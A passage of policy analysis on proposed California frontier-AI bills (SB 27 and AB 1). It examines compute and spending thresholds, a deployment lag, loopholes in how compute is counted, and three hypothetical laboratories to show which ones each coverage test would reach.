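Training loss works better as a trigger for some duties than for others. If a low loss led only to reporting and testing, a developer would have little reason to manipulate the loss, and it would be a better guide than compute to which pretrained models deserve attention. But a developer would have an enormous incentive to cheat if a low loss meant stopping work worth billions of dollars.

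### SB 27 and the combined test

California lawmakers introduced two bills on December 7, 2026 that take different approaches to coverage. AB 1 keeps the structure of SB 53, adds outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). The strictest rules in SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, include the deployment lag and would apply only to developers that both have a model above 10^25 FLOP and spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, counting compute and staff pay.

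Besides the deployment lag, SB 27 would cap the share of its computing power that a company may use for frontier research. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of computing for safety.

Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill, point to several ways around the combined test. Spending counts only if it goes to models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company that spends $3 billion a year on research, but only $900 million of it on models that large, would not qualify. A company that does qualify could still use smaller models for its research, which the lag doesn't cover.

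They believe that methods already improve fast enough for a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP to beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. At efficiency gains of 2.7-fold and 6-fold a year, a new model at 10^25 FLOP would match a 3 × 10^25 model that was 7 to 13 months old, but a 10^26 model would have to be 15 to 28 months old. Their claim therefore holds easily if a company's older models are near the threshold, but requires much faster progress if they are far above it. In both cases, a longer lag makes the loophole more attractive because the small model is compared with older models.

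The research cap also has a measurement problem, because each developer may choose how to count its operations. Suppose a company has 100 new chips that run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and 100 old chips that match the new ones on 16-bit numbers but run no faster on 8-bit ones. It uses the old chips for research and the new ones to serve customers. Research takes 50% of its capacity if it counts at 16-bit speeds but 33% if it counts at 8-bit speeds, even though the chips and the work are the same.

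Neither bill is law, and the legislature's session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Congress could also block the bills. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan federal draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

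### Three developers

Three hypothetical companies, each with a dangerous model, illustrate the effect of combining the tests. A small laboratory spends $80 million a year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An efficient laboratory spends $3 billion a year, but its largest model took only 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A large laboratory spends $10 billion a year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

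| Developer | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above $1 billion a year | Both required, as in SB 27 | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Efficient laboratory | Missed | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Large laboratory | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A rule that requires both tests to be met misses everything that either test alone would miss. Requiring only one covers these three cases, but it also covers every harmless start-up above 10^25 FLOP and every big spender whose AI poses no unusual danger.

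SB 27 is meant to slow AI research by AI systems. Its failure to cover the small laboratory does little harm, because $80 million doesn't buy enough computing to advance the frontier. But missing the efficient laboratory is a serious failure, since that laboratory has the money and its methods are so good that it needs no model above the threshold. The bill still needs a compute test to separate frontier research from the billions of dollars that companies spend on warehouse robots or film recommendations. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. A lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, would keep the distinction and cover the efficient laboratory.

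For a biological threat, the small laboratory matters as much as the other two, since one dangerous model is enough. In that case, it makes more sense to let either test trigger the requirements, and to require only a report and a set of cheap automated evaluations. Heavier duties could then depend on the results of those evaluations.
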